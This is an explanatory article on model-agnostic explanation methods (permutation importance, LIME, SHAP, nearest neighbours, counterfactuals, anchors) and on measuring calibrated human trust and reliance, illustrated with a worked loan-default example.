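# Which model-agnostic explanations help people understand an AI model, notice its uncertainty and calibrate their trust in it

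## What should an explanation do for someone who decides with an AI?

Explainable AI is machine-learning research that tries to explain, in a way people can use, why a model produced a particular output. Much of it studies AI-assisted decision making, in which a model makes a prediction and a person, who can follow or ignore it, makes the decision. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) surveys experiments on this arrangement, with tasks ranging from medical diagnosis and loan approval to predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. In such fields, safety, ethical and legal concerns often make full automation undesirable, but people working without assistance can be slow and inaccurate.

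A loan officer at a bank has to judge whether an applicant will repay. The officer reads the file (income, existing debts, years in the present job, late payments) and leans towards yes. A model trained on the bank's earlier loans then predicts that the applicant will default. The officer can refuse the loan, grant it anyway, or spend another half hour on the file. The prediction may come with an explanation. It might rank the features that affect the model's predictions most overall, show how far each entry in this file pushed the prediction towards or away from default, list similar past applicants and what became of their loans, or give a small change to the file that would have changed the prediction. What should the explanation enable the officer to do that the prediction alone does not?

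### Reading a model, or explaining it from outside

Some models need no added explanation because a person can read them directly. For example, the officer can follow the branches of a short decision tree from "debts above half of yearly income" to "default". Molnar (2025), in the textbook chapter *Methods Overview*, calls such models interpretable by design, but would reserve "entirely interpretable" for the very simplest of them. In a regression with hundreds of features, a person can read each coefficient but can hardly take in the whole model. A neural network is even harder to understand, since a single prediction may involve millions of multiplications. Its owner can look up every one of them but, on Buijsman's (2026) account of opaque systems, still lacks an explanation of why the system produced a particular output.

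A post-hoc explanation is an account of a prediction, computed after the model has been trained. Some post-hoc methods are model-specific and examine the model's internals, for instance to find which kinds of image one neuron in a network responds to most. A model-agnostic method uses only the model's inputs and outputs, so it works on a tree, a neural network or any other model that returns predictions. Molnar describes the common procedure: sample some data, alter them, collect the model's predictions for the altered data, and aggregate the results. To find out how much the model depends on existing debts, an analyst can shuffle the debt figures among a thousand past applicants and measure how many more mistakes the model makes. If the number of mistakes hardly grows, the model makes little use of debts or can recover the same information from other entries.

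The shuffling test gives a global explanation, one that describes the model's average behaviour over a dataset. A local explanation describes a single prediction, which is usually what the officer considering an applicant wants to understand. The two can differ, since years in the job may matter little across all applicants but still have been decisive for this one. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) warn in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* that local explanations can also look inconsistent with one another, because a flexible model may use the same feature differently depending on the applicant's other details.

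Readable models and post-hoc methods overlap. Molnar points out that multiplying each coefficient of a linear regression by the applicant's value for that feature, then subtracting the feature's average effect, gives Shapley values. These measure how much each feature contributed to a prediction, and researchers normally class them as model-agnostic.

### Confidence, trust and reliance

Model confidence is the probability that the model assigns to its own prediction. On a yes-or-no question it normally runs from 50 to 100 per cent, and low confidence means high uncertainty. If the screen shows only the label, the officer can't tell a "will default" at 55 per cent from one at 97 per cent. Confidence helps the officer anticipate errors only if it matches how often the model is right, so that about four in five predictions made at 80 per cent confidence turn out to be correct.

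Trust is a person's attitude towards the model, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. Reliance is what the person does with the model's advice. Both terms come from older research on automated machinery, which Lee and See (2004) reviewed in *Trust in Automation*. They treat trust as a guide to reliance when the automation is too complex for anyone to understand completely. However, Raees and Papangelis (2026) observe in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that someone may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it. Someone else may trust a system highly because its output agrees with their own views, without having examined the advice.

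*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) defines trust as requiring risk, so the person must see that a wrong prediction is possible and would do harm. The loan officer meets this condition because a bad loan loses money. Many experiments don't meet it, such as those in which volunteers label trivial examples and report "trusting" the model.

Reliance can go wrong in two ways. Over-reliance is following wrong advice, as when the model predicts default for an applicant who would have repaid, and the loan officer abandons a sound first judgement and refuses the loan. Under-reliance is rejecting right advice, as when the model correctly predicts default but the officer grants the loan because the applicant made a good impression in the interview. Lee and See called much the same errors "misuse" and "disuse" of automation. Some researchers define the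 terms more narrowly. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts a case as over-reliance only if the person first gave the right answer and then abandoned it for the model's wrong one. One reason for the narrower definition is that the final decision doesn't always show whether the person relied on the model. An officer who had already decided to refuse the loan, and then sees "will default", may have relied on the model or ignored it, and the decision would be the same.

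Calibrated reliance, which many papers call "appropriate reliance", means following the AI's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, so the person has to judge each case. An officer who accepts every prediction of a model that is right nine times in ten will decide well on average, but will repeat all of the model's mistakes and can never do better than the model. Raees and Papangelis class this as compliance. Complementary performance, where person and model together decide better than either does alone, requires the officer to overrule the model at least sometimes, and to be right more often than not when doing so.

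Trust is calibrated when it is high where the model deserves it and low where it does not. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, give the usual definition, a correspondence between perceived and actual trustworthiness. Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted only if the model's trustworthiness causes it, so that a change in the model's real ability would change the trust. If the officer trusts the model because the software looks expensive, the trust is unwarranted, even if the model is excellent. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) also says that trust can be at the appropriate level without being warranted.

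Benk and Sokol note that researchers measure calibrated trust and calibrated reliance in largely the same way, for example by counting how often people agree with the model and follow it. A published result about "trust" may therefore be about behaviour, so the reader has to check what the study measured.

Benk and Sokol also object to the idea of calibration outside well-defined problems, because it presupposes that somebody knows the correct answer. A bank eventually learns whether a loan it granted was repaid, but never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. There is also no agreed answer to whether a loan was good for the applicant's life. Experimenters can make calibration measurable by using past cases with recorded outcomes, but those cases are better defined than the problem a loan officer usually faces.

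### Three aims that can come apart

In *Are Explanations Helpful?* (2021) and the longer *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2022), Wang and Yin judged explanations by three aims drawn from the earlier literature: improving people's understanding of the model, helping them recognise its uncertainty, and supporting calibrated trust in it.

For the loan officer, understanding the model means knowing which features it uses and being able to anticipate its predictions. Researchers test this by asking people to guess the prediction for a new case, say what would happen if one entry changed, or name the most influential feature. Recognising uncertainty means telling a prediction with 55 per cent confidence from one with 97 per cent, so that the officer spends the extra half hour on the less certain file. Calibrated trust means relying on the model where it is reliable and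 relying on it less elsewhere.

Understanding a model does not necessarily lead to calibrated trust in it. Suppose the model predicts default for anyone who changed jobs in the past year, and the explanation names the job change every time. After a dozen files, the officer can predict the model's output perfectly. Then a nurse applies who left one hospital for a better-paid post at another, and the officer correctly expects the model to predict default. Whether that prediction is a mistake depends on how reliably people repay after moving to a better job, which the explanation doesn't cover. An officer with twenty years in lending may well spot the error, but a newcomer who understands the model equally well could still refuse the loan.

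Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) turned this observation into a formal argument in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*. They write *f*(*x*) for the true answer in case *x* and *g*(*x*) for the model's prediction. The model's error *z*(*x*) is 1 where the two differ and 0 where they agree. Explanation methods mostly derive their output from *g*, but to know *z* a person also needs *f*. On a yes-or-no question, someone who sees the prediction knows whether it is wrong exactly when they know the right answer, since if "yes" is wrong the answer must be "no". Chen and colleagues conclude that without some assumption about what people already know or believe about the task, which they call human intuitions, an explanation may help people understand *g* but cannot help them understand *f* or *z*.

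That result holds only for people with no prior knowledge of the task, and almost everyone who judges a loan application has some idea of what makes a borrower risky. The result therefore shows that explanations help people catch errors only in combination with what they already know, not that explanations are useless for this. Jacovi and colleagues make a similar point with a different argument. A layperson may follow every branch of a small decision tree for a task that demands expert knowledge and still have no grounds for trusting it, because they have no prior idea of what good reasoning on that task looks like.

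Someone can also understand a model's predictions without noticing its uncertainty, or notice its uncertainty and still trust it too much. An officer who can always predict when the model will choose the label "default" may not know whether it gave that label a probability of 51 or 99 per cent. Even an officer who reads the model's confidence correctly can be misled, because models sometimes make mistakes with high confidence, and taking that confidence at face value makes the officer more inclined to follow them.

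People can calibrate their trust in a model without understanding how it works. An officer who has learned from experience that the model does badly on self-employed applicants can give its output less weight for them. Jacovi and colleagues describe an extreme example, a model that answers a two-way question correctly only half the time, no better than chance, but whose errors fall mostly in certain kinds of case. If an explanation reveals which kinds, a user has good reason to trust the model on the others, even though its average accuracy has not changed.

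Experimental evidence also suggests that success on one measure does not predict success on another. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared evaluations on actual decisions with evaluations on proxy tasks, such as guessing the model's output, that stand in for those decisions. Neither the proxy-task results nor people's own ratings predicted how well they performed on the actual decisions. An explanation that loan officers find clear, and that lets them anticipate the model's output, may therefore not improve their lending decisions.

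### Why developers like model-agnostic methods

Model-agnostic explanations have considerable practical advantages, which Ribeiro and colleagues described early on. A bank that uses them can train whatever kind of model predicts best, replace it next year without teaching its officers to read a new display, and compare two candidate models in the same format. It can also give different people different explanations of one model, which fits the view of NIST, the US standards institute, that no single type of explanation suits all users. Users differ in how much detail they want. Ribeiro and colleagues cite one case in which users found 41 rules overwhelming and another in which a user worked through 29,050.

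Another advantage is that the explanation can use terms people know, even if the model doesn't use them. Ribeiro and colleagues gave the sentence "This is not bad." to two programs that judge whether a sentence is positive or negative. One was a simple regression on single words, and the other was a neural network that used long strings of numbers to represent whole sentences. The same kind of bar chart, showing words and their weights, could explain both programs' judgments.

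They concede that the approach has drawbacks. A very complex model remains hard to understand as a whole, some legal or ethical settings require an exact explanation, and a readable model built on a few well-chosen features is sometimes just as accurate. Molnar adds that methods that divide a prediction among its features are themselves a kind of model on top of the original, so they may not be suitable for justifying high-stakes decisions.

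Almost all of these advantages, though, go to the people who build and maintain the system. Designers have given less thought to whether explanations help the officer decide better. The post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* presents an argument by Guo, Ustun and a co-author that modern methods describe how a model maps inputs to outputs without considering deeply how anyone will use the description. They want researchers to design and evaluate each explanation for a specific purpose.

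Only experiments with people can show whether an explanation improves their decisions, and those experiments need an AI-only condition, in which people see the model's prediction without an explanation. Otherwise, if people given a prediction and an explanation do better than people given neither, the prediction alone may account for the improvement. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan et al., 2021) compared all three conditions on real datasets. Seeing a prediction tended to make people's decisions more accurate, but there was no conclusive evidence that adding an explanation improved accuracy further.

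## How do the main methods work, and what does each one show?

The methods are easiest to compare on a model small enough to check by hand. Suppose the bank's model uses only three entries from the file. It combines them into the log-odds of default, the logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment:

log-odds of default = −1.0 + 0.8 × missed payments − 0.5 × years in job + 1.0 × high debt

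High debt is 1 for applicants whose debts exceed half their yearly income and 0 for everyone else. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 50 per cent, so the model predicts default whenever the total is above 0. On average, past applicants had missed 1 payment and spent 4 years in their job, and 40 per cent of them had high debt. The loan officer's current applicant has missed 3 payments, spent 2 years in the job and does not have high debt. The total is −1.0 + 2.4 − 1.0 + 0 = 0.4, a default probability of about 60 per cent, so the screen shows "will default".

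This model is a useful example, though it is too simple to need a post-hoc explanation, because the reader can check every explanation against its formula. That is impossible with a large neural network.

### Permutation feature importance

Researchers call the shuffling test permutation feature importance. It gives each past applicant another applicant's figure for one feature. Suppose the loan model makes 100 errors on 1,000 applicants before shuffling. It makes 150 after an analyst shuffles missed payments, 190 after shuffling years in job and 110 after shuffling high debt.

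*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature's importance as the increase in average error after shuffling, which is 0.05 for missed payments. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) divides the error after shuffling by the error before, which gives 1.5. A ratio of 1 means the model does not rely on the feature, and 2 means its error doubles when the feature is shuffled.

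Years in job ranks highest, although it has the smallest weight of the three features, because applicants differ more in their years in the job than in the other two. Hooker and Mentch (2019) prove in *Please Stop Permuting Features* that in ordinary linear regression, a feature's permutation importance is proportional to its squared weight times its variance. If missed payments have a standard deviation of 1 and years in job a standard deviation of 3, this product is 0.64 for missed payments, 2.25 for years in job and 0.24 for high debt. The same products determine how far shuffling moves the loan model's log-odds, even though the model is not an ordinary linear regression.

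This ranking shows the officer that the model uses years in job heavily, but not whether more years raise or lower the risk. The ranking is also the same for every applicant, including this one, whose most unusual entry is the three missed payments.

The ranking describes one model rather than lending in general, because another model could predict equally well from different entries. If that model used credit-card balances in place of missed payments, shuffling missed payments would not reduce its accuracy. Fisher and colleagues therefore compute a feature's highest and lowest importance among all models of a given kind that predict nearly as well as a reference model. They applied this to COMPAS, a commercial score with a secret formula that US courts use to predict reoffending. They concluded that race, sex and their possible proxies were probably not the dominant factors in the score.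 This conclusion assumes that at least one of the accurate models they examined relies on those features as much as COMPAS does.

### LIME

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, explains a single prediction by imitating the model close to one case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure. The program creates thousands of artificial cases by altering the real one. For a text it deletes words at random, and for a table like the loan file it usually adds random noise to the entries. It then collects the model's prediction for each artificial case and gives the case a weight according to how close it is to the real one:

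π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here *x* is the real case, *z* an artificial one, *D* the distance between them and σ a width that the analyst chooses. With σ set to 1, an artificial applicant at a distance of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.78, and one at a distance of 2 gets a weight of 0.02. Finally, the program fits a simple linear model *h*, called a surrogate, to the predictions of the original model *g*. It looks for the *h* that minimises

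Σ π(z) × (g(z) − h(z))²

while using no more than a fixed number of features, so that the result is short enough to read.

If close neighbours dominate the fit, the surrogate for the loan applicant will add about 19 percentage points to the probability of default for each further missed payment, subtract about 12 for each further year in the job, and add about 20 for taking on high debt. These estimates hold only near this applicant. For someone whose probability of default is already 95 per cent, another missed payment adds less than 3 points, because the probability can't go above 100.

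A list like this can show that a model is accurate for bad reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a program that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. It classified 94 per cent of the test posts correctly, but in the post they examined, the prediction depended on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the training posts, and 99 per cent of those belonged to the atheism group. The program would probably fail on posts from other sources, which could not be seen from its test accuracy.

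The officer cannot tell from a LIME list how much another applicant can differ from the present one before the slopes stop applying. The list also leaves out any features beyond the chosen number, and any effect that two features have only in combination.

### SHAP

SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, measures how each feature moves a prediction away from a baseline, usually the model's average output. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the calculation from game theory, where Shapley values divide a team's winnings among its members according to what each one adds.

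For the loan model, the average log-odds are −1.0 + 0.8 − 2.0 + 0.4 = −1.8, which correspond to a probability of about 14 per cent. The applicant's log-odds are 0.4, so the features have to account for a difference of 2.2. Someone who knows nothing about the applicant would start from the average and could then learn the entries one at a time. The applicant has missed 3 payments, compared with an average of 1, which raises the expected log-odds by 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. Two years in the job, compared with an average of 4, raises them by another 1.0, and not having high debt lowers them by 0.4. Added to the average, these changes give the model's output, −1.8 + 1.6 + 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.4. Lundberg and Lee call this property "local accuracy". Methods that divide a prediction into parts that add up in this way are additive.

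In this model the order of learning makes no difference, provided the features are independent of one another. In most models it does, and the Shapley formula averages over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

*M* is the number of features, *S* is any set of features that does not include feature *i*, and |*S*| is the number of features in that set. *v*(*S*) is the model's expected output for someone who knows only the values of the features in *S*, so the last bracket is the change from learning *i* next. The fraction is the proportion of all orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. With three features there are six orders, and for missed payments the change is 1.6 in each.

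Suppose a different model adds 1.2 to the log-odds only if an applicant has both missed at least 3 payments and spent less than 3 years in the job. The baseline is an applicant with neither problem. If the missed payments are considered first, they add nothing, and the years in the job then add the whole 1.2. In the opposite order, the payments add the whole 1.2. SHAP gives each feature the average of the two orders, 0.6. The officer, who sees only two contributions of 0.6, can't tell that correcting either problem would remove the full 1.2.

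Lundberg and Lee also proved that Shapley values are the only additive contributions with three properties. The first two are local accuracy and a contribution of zero for any missing feature. The third is consistency, which means that a feature's contribution does not fall if the model changes so that the feature matters at least as much as before, whichever other features are present. Developers often cite this proof as a reason to prefer SHAP. However, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the proof takes *v*(*S*) as given, and that the choice of *v* has its own consequences.

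In the loan case, suppose that applicants who have missed 3 payments have spent an average of 3 years in their job, rather than 4. Someone who learns about the missed payments can then guess that the applicant has been in the job for less time than usual. If *v* takes account of such guesses, learning about the payments first raises the log-odds by 2.1 instead of 1.6, and learning about the job afterwards adds only 0.5. With this choice, a feature that the model never uses can receive a contribution because it is correlated with one that the model does use. If *v* ignores the correlation, each contribution reflects the model's own formula, but the program fills in unknown entries without regard to the known ones and can create applicants who could not exist.

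The explanation also depends on the choice of baseline. *The Explanation Game* (2019) mentions two common baselines: the model's average output and its output for a chosen reference case. Suppose the officer compares the applicant with someone who has missed 2 payments, has spent 2 years in the job and does not have high debt. The baseline is then −0.4, missed payments contribute +0.8, and the other two features contribute nothing. The short time in the job contributed +1.0 when the comparison was with the average applicant, and it now contributes nothing even though the model and the applicant are the same.

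Exact Shapley values take much more computation as features are added, because three features have 8 possible subsets while twenty have more than a million. Lundberg and Lee therefore proposed Kernel SHAP, which samples subsets and fits a weighted linear regression, much as LIME does. Unlike LIME, it uses weights that they derived so that the regression gives Shapley values.

People may see something simpler than these numbers. Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai (2023), in *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?*, showed some participants two lists, one of features that raised a defendant's predicted risk above the average and one of features that lowered it, each in order of importance. Others saw only the top feature from each list. In the loan case, the shorter version would show the missed payments and the absence of high debt but leave out the time in the job,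 which contributes more than twice as much as the debt does.

### Nearest neighbours

To produce a nearest-neighbour explanation, the program measures the distance from the applicant to every past case and shows the closest few with their outcomes. For example, it might show five past applicants, three of whom defaulted.

Everything depends on how the program measures distance. A year in the job and a missed payment are different things, and somebody has to decide how much of one equals how much of the other. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, faced the same problem when they looked for small changes to a case. They suggest dividing each difference by the feature's median absolute deviation, which is the typical gap between a person's value and the middle value, and then adding up the results:

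d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

A one-unit change then counts for less in features that vary widely. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019) use a similar rule for numerical features in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*. For categorical features, they set the distance to 1 if the two cases differ and 0 if they match. They describe this as a simple solution to a hard problem, since a category's frequency in the data is a poor guide to how hard it is to move into that category.

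Anna and Ben are two past applicants without high debt. Anna had missed 3 payments and spent 5 years in her job, and Ben had missed 5 payments and spent 2 years in his. Without scaling, Ben is closer to the present applicant, at a distance of 2 against Anna's 3. If each difference is divided by the median absolute deviation, and that is 1 for missed payments and 2 for years in job, Anna's distance falls to 1.5 and she is closer. The model gives log-odds of default of −1.1 for Anna and 2.0 for Ben. If both turned out as predicted, the choice of scale alone could change the display from three defaults in five to two in five.

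Three in five matches the model's probability of 60 per cent only by coincidence here, because the model's probability comes from its formula and the neighbours' outcomes come from the bank's records. If the bank replaced the model and kept the same distance measure, the officer would see the same five people. In Chen and colleagues' terms, the neighbours are evidence about *f*, the true answer, more than about *g*, the model's prediction. This can help someone catch the model's mistakes, but the display explains little about how the model reached its prediction.

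Five cases are also a small sample, so if 60 per cent of all similar applicants default, about one display in three would show two defaults or fewer. The neighbours can only come from people the bank lent to, because it never learned whether those it refused would have repaid.

Some versions also select examples by their outcome. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) describes example-based explanations as comparable cases whose outcomes are similar to the model's prediction. In the loan example, applying this definition strictly would remove the neighbours who repaid and show only those who defaulted.

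### Counterfactual explanations

For the loan applicant, one more year in the job lowers the log-odds from 0.4 to −0.1, which flips the prediction. A counterfactual explanation would read: "If the applicant had been in the job for 3 years instead of 2, the model would have predicted repayment."

Wachter and colleagues find such changes by solving

minimise over x′: λ × (g(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where *x*′ is the altered case, *y*′ the prediction wanted and *d* the distance. The first term penalises an altered case for missing the wanted prediction, and the second penalises it for moving far from the original. The program raises λ and solves the problem again until the new prediction is close enough to *y*′. It also starts from several random points, because a search of this kind can get stuck on a solution that is better than its immediate surroundings but not the best overall.

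The way distance is measured matters here as much as it does for neighbours. Having one fewer missed payment would also change the loan prediction, with log-odds of −0.4. On the scaled measure, the extra year is a distance of 0.5 and one fewer missed payment is a distance of 1, so the program chooses the extra year. Without scaling, both changes are a distance of 1.

Wachter and colleagues showed that a poor choice of distance measure can produce implausible counterfactuals. They used a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, and searched for the changes that would give each student an average prediction. With unscaled distance, the search produced values such as 0.3 and −1.0 for race, which the data recorded only as 0 or 1. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, the search changed the grade average instead,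 to 8.4 for one student and −1.6 for another. Dividing each squared difference by the feature's standard deviation brought the grade averages back to a plausible range.

A single counterfactual may be useless to the person concerned. Nobody can undo a missed payment, and a year in the job takes a year. DiCE, the method of Mothilal and colleagues, therefore produces a set of *k* different answers by minimising

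(1/k) Σ loss(g(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ × det(K)

Each *cᵢ* is one counterfactual. The first term penalises counterfactuals that don't change the prediction to *y*, and the second penalises those far from the original case *x*. The third term rewards variety, measured by det(*K*), the determinant of a table *K* with an entry of 1 / (1 + distance) for every pair of counterfactuals. The determinant is zero if two counterfactuals are identical and grows as they move apart. For the loan, "one more year in the job" and "one fewer missed payment" are a scaled distance of 1.5 apart, which gives a determinant of 0.84. "One more year" and "two more years" are only 0.5 apart, which gives 0.56, so the more varied pair scores better in DiCE if the other terms are equal.

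DiCE's published loss falls to zero only when the log-odds are a full unit past the decision boundary, so DiCE does not simply look for the smallest change that crosses it. The applicant with one extra year would still get a penalty of 0.9, and the one with three extra years would get none. After the search, DiCE adjusts the counterfactuals so that fewer features change. *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026) also treats closeness and a small number of changed features as the main requirements for a counterfactual, and presents diversity as DiCE's addition.

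The published version of DiCE follows the slope of the model's output, so it isn't fully model-agnostic: it needs a model whose output changes smoothly. Random search removes that restriction. Ibrahim and colleagues used randomly generated DiCE examples with a model made of decision trees, whose output changes in steps, and showed three counterfactuals for each defendant.

Mothilal and colleagues stress that a counterfactual is always true of the model, which is an advantage over LIME. It reports the model's own output for an altered case, not the output of a surrogate. But a true counterfactual can still mislead. The extra year in the job flips the loan prediction, yet the explanation leaves out missed payments, which contributed more. Wachter and colleagues warn about this in connection with discrimination. A counterfactual that changes someone's race shows that the decision depended on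 race, but race may also have mattered when the counterfactual leaves it unchanged.

A counterfactual can also recommend impossible changes. Mothilal and colleagues give the example of advising someone to get a higher degree and become younger. Their program lets users fix certain features, limit the range of others, or penalize some changes more heavily, and they propose removing counterfactuals that violate known causal rules. Someone has to supply those rules, because the model has no information about which changes are possible. Ibrahim and colleagues, for instance, kept every defendant's age between 18 and 96, but that did not prevent a counterfactual from making a defendant younger.

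*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) explains a prediction with an anchor, a rule that is enough to keep the prediction the same, with high probability, whatever the other features are. For the loan applicant, such a rule would be "at least 3 missed payments and at most 2 years in the job". Anyone who meets both conditions has log-odds of at least 0.4, with or without high debt. Unlike LIME's slopes, the rule shows which other applicants it applies to. The Alan Turing Institute lists drawbacks including the need to cut continuous features into ranges, the amount of computation required, and the fact that the method sometimes finds no rule that is precise enough.

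### How an explanation can misdescribe the model

Surrogate error occurs when the simple model in an explanation does not match the original. Suppose a bank's model gives a 70 per cent probability of default to everyone with less than 3 years in their job and 20 per cent to everyone else. For an applicant with 2 years, LIME with a narrow width would give almost all the weight to artificial cases below 3 years, where the prediction is constant, and would wrongly indicate that time in the job hardly matters. With a greater width, cases with 3 years or more would also carry substantial weight, and LIME would wrongly indicate that risk declines steadily with every year.

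Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation when a model is strongly non-linear even close to the case. They suggest measuring how well the surrogate matches the model on the sampled cases and showing the user the result. Wachter and colleagues describe a trade-off between a local surrogate's accuracy, how easy it is to understand and how large an area it covers. In their tests, local surrogates gave widely varying estimates of a feature's importance even for a model with a single input.

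LIME can also be unstable. It draws its artificial cases at random, so two runs on the same applicant can give different slopes. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this randomness because distant cases get little weight, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that the uncertainty in fitting a LIME explanation is too important to overlook. An analyst can test for instability by repeating the calculation with new random cases and a different width, but the officer normally sees the result of only one run.

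Unrealistic inputs are a more basic problem, since shuffling, LIME and the usual form of SHAP all use predictions for made-up cases. If the loan file also contained the applicant's age, shuffling the years in the job could produce a 22-year-old with 30 years of service. Hooker and Mentch point out that shuffling pregnancy status in a medical dataset produces pregnant men. The model was not trained on such cases, so its predictions for them are unreliable, and the explanation averages them with the reliable ones.

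Hooker and Mentch tested how much this matters on 2,000 artificial cases with ten features of known importance, two of which had a correlation of 0.9. They trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and a neural network to predict the outcome. Shuffling ranked the two correlated features above three others that were equally important, and often above one that was more important. When all ten features were independent, the ranking was correct. Ordinary linear regression ranked the features correctly in both situations, because its predictions for impossible cases follow the same straight line as its predictions for real ones. The error therefore occurs when a flexible model is trained on correlated features, which is common in practice.

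Borgonovo and colleagues argue that every non-trivial importance measure based on shuffling, including SHAP, has this fault. One of their remedies is to predict each feature from the others and shuffle only the part that the others fail to predict. They first convert the values to a standard bell curve, so that the shuffled values stay within the range of the real data. They prove that the artificial cases then follow the same distribution as the real ones if the relations between the features have a mathematical form called a Gaussian copula.

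Their remedy also changes the meaning of the number, which now measures only the information that a feature adds to the others. If the file contained both the number of missed payments and a credit score calculated from it, each could look unimportant, even if the model relied heavily on the pair. Hooker and Mentch recommend similar restricted shuffling, or removing a feature and retraining the model. Retraining avoids impossible cases, but it shows how well a new model can do without the feature rather than how much the present model uses it.

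Someone who wants to hide a model's bias can exploit the difference between real cases and the artificial ones that LIME and SHAP generate. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed that a model can discriminate by race while both methods give innocuous-looking explanations of its predictions. A harmless-looking list of features is therefore weak evidence of fairness for a regulator who can examine a bank's model only from outside. Researchers are still working on defences, including *SHLIME* (2025).

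Explanations can disagree even when they all correctly describe the same model, in this case a short formula. For the loan applicant, LIME gives years in job a negative slope because each further year lowers the risk, while SHAP gives it a positive contribution because this applicant has fewer years than average. High debt has a positive slope in LIME and a negative contribution in SHAP. Permutation importance ranks years in job first, SHAP ranks missed payments first, and the nearest counterfactual changes only years in job.

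Lundberg and Lee point out that explanations can also disagree because LIME's developers chose its weights by rule of thumb. With those weights, LIME's contributions generally don't equal Shapley values, so they may not add up to the prediction or may violate consistency. Anyone who has the loan formula can work out why two displays differ, but an officer whose bank uses a neural network has no such formula and can't tell from the screen whether the displays measure different things or one of them misrepresents the model.

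## How can one measure whether reliance is calibrated?

Researchers can test whether an explanation improves people's reliance on the model, which an officer can't judge just by looking at the screen. In most of these experiments, the officer gives an answer for each application without help, sees the model's advice, and then gives a final answer. This human-first procedure comes from psychological research on how people use advice from others, where researchers call it the judge-advisor system.

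The first answer shows which officers were misled by wrong advice and which would have made the same mistake anyway. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) consider this difference important, especially ethically.

Asking for a first answer may also change how people decide. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen that compared several ways of presenting advice and found that people performed best when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing it. Someone who has just written "will repay" has a reason to look closely at a prediction of default, while an officer who sees the file and the prediction together may look less closely. Human-first experiments could therefore make reliance look better calibrated than it is at a bank that shows both at once.

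### From agreement to two ratios

The simplest measures don't account for whether the advice was right. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the agreement fraction as the share of all final answers that match the advice, and the switch fraction as the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts the advice. Both rise when people follow the model more, even if its advice is wrong.

Other measures count right and wrong advice separately. *Selective Explanations* (2023) defines over-reliance as the percentage of cases with wrong advice in which the person's decision matches the advice. The corresponding measure of under-reliance is the percentage of cases with right advice in which the decision does not match it. Neither measure requires the person to answer before seeing the advice.

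Schemmer and colleagues count only the cases in which the first answer and the advice differ. Agreement alone doesn't reveal reliance, and if the officer drops an answer that the model has just confirmed, it is doubtful whether the change has anything to do with reliance either. The remaining cases give two ratios:

RAIR = initial errors corrected after right advice / all initial errors that met right advice

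RSR = right first answers kept against wrong advice / all right first answers that met wrong advice

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) both run from 0 to 1, and perfectly calibrated reliance would score 1 on each. An officer who always follows the model has an RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and one who never follows it has the reverse, but neither is judging individual cases. Officers show judgement when they follow right advice more often than wrong advice, which means their RAIR is greater than 1 − RSR.

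### A hundred loan applications

Suppose officers judge 100 applications. The officers' first answer and the model's answer are both right on 50, only the model is right on 30, only the officers are right on 10, and both are wrong on 10. Alone, the officers would be right on 60 per cent of applications and the model on 80 per cent.

Without explanations, the officers switch to the model's answer in 15 of the 30 cases where only the model is right. They keep their own answer in 6 of the 10 cases where only they are right. With explanations, they switch in 24 of the 30 but keep their answer in only 2 of the 10. They never change an answer that matches the model's.

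| Measure | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that are right | 71% | 76% |
| Final answers that match the advice (agreement fraction) | 79% | 92% |
| Disagreements in which officers switch (switch fraction) | 47.5% | 80% |
| Initial errors corrected by right advice (RAIR) | 50% | 80% |
| Right first answers kept against wrong advice (RSR) | 60% | 20% |
| Right first answers given up for wrong advice (1 − RSR) | 40% | 80% |
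| Wrong advice that the final answer matches | 70% | 90% |
| Right advice that the final answer does not match | 19% | 7.5% |

Judged by accuracy alone, the explanations helped, because the officers now get 5 more cases right. But when they disagree with the advice, they switch to it 80 per cent of the time, whether it is right or wrong. Switching at random equally often would, on average, give the same accuracy. Before they saw explanations, the officers followed right advice in 50 per cent of disagreements and wrong advice in 40 per cent. Switching at random just as often would then have given an accuracy of 69.5 per cent, so their judgement about when to switch added 1.5 points, whereas with explanations it adds none.

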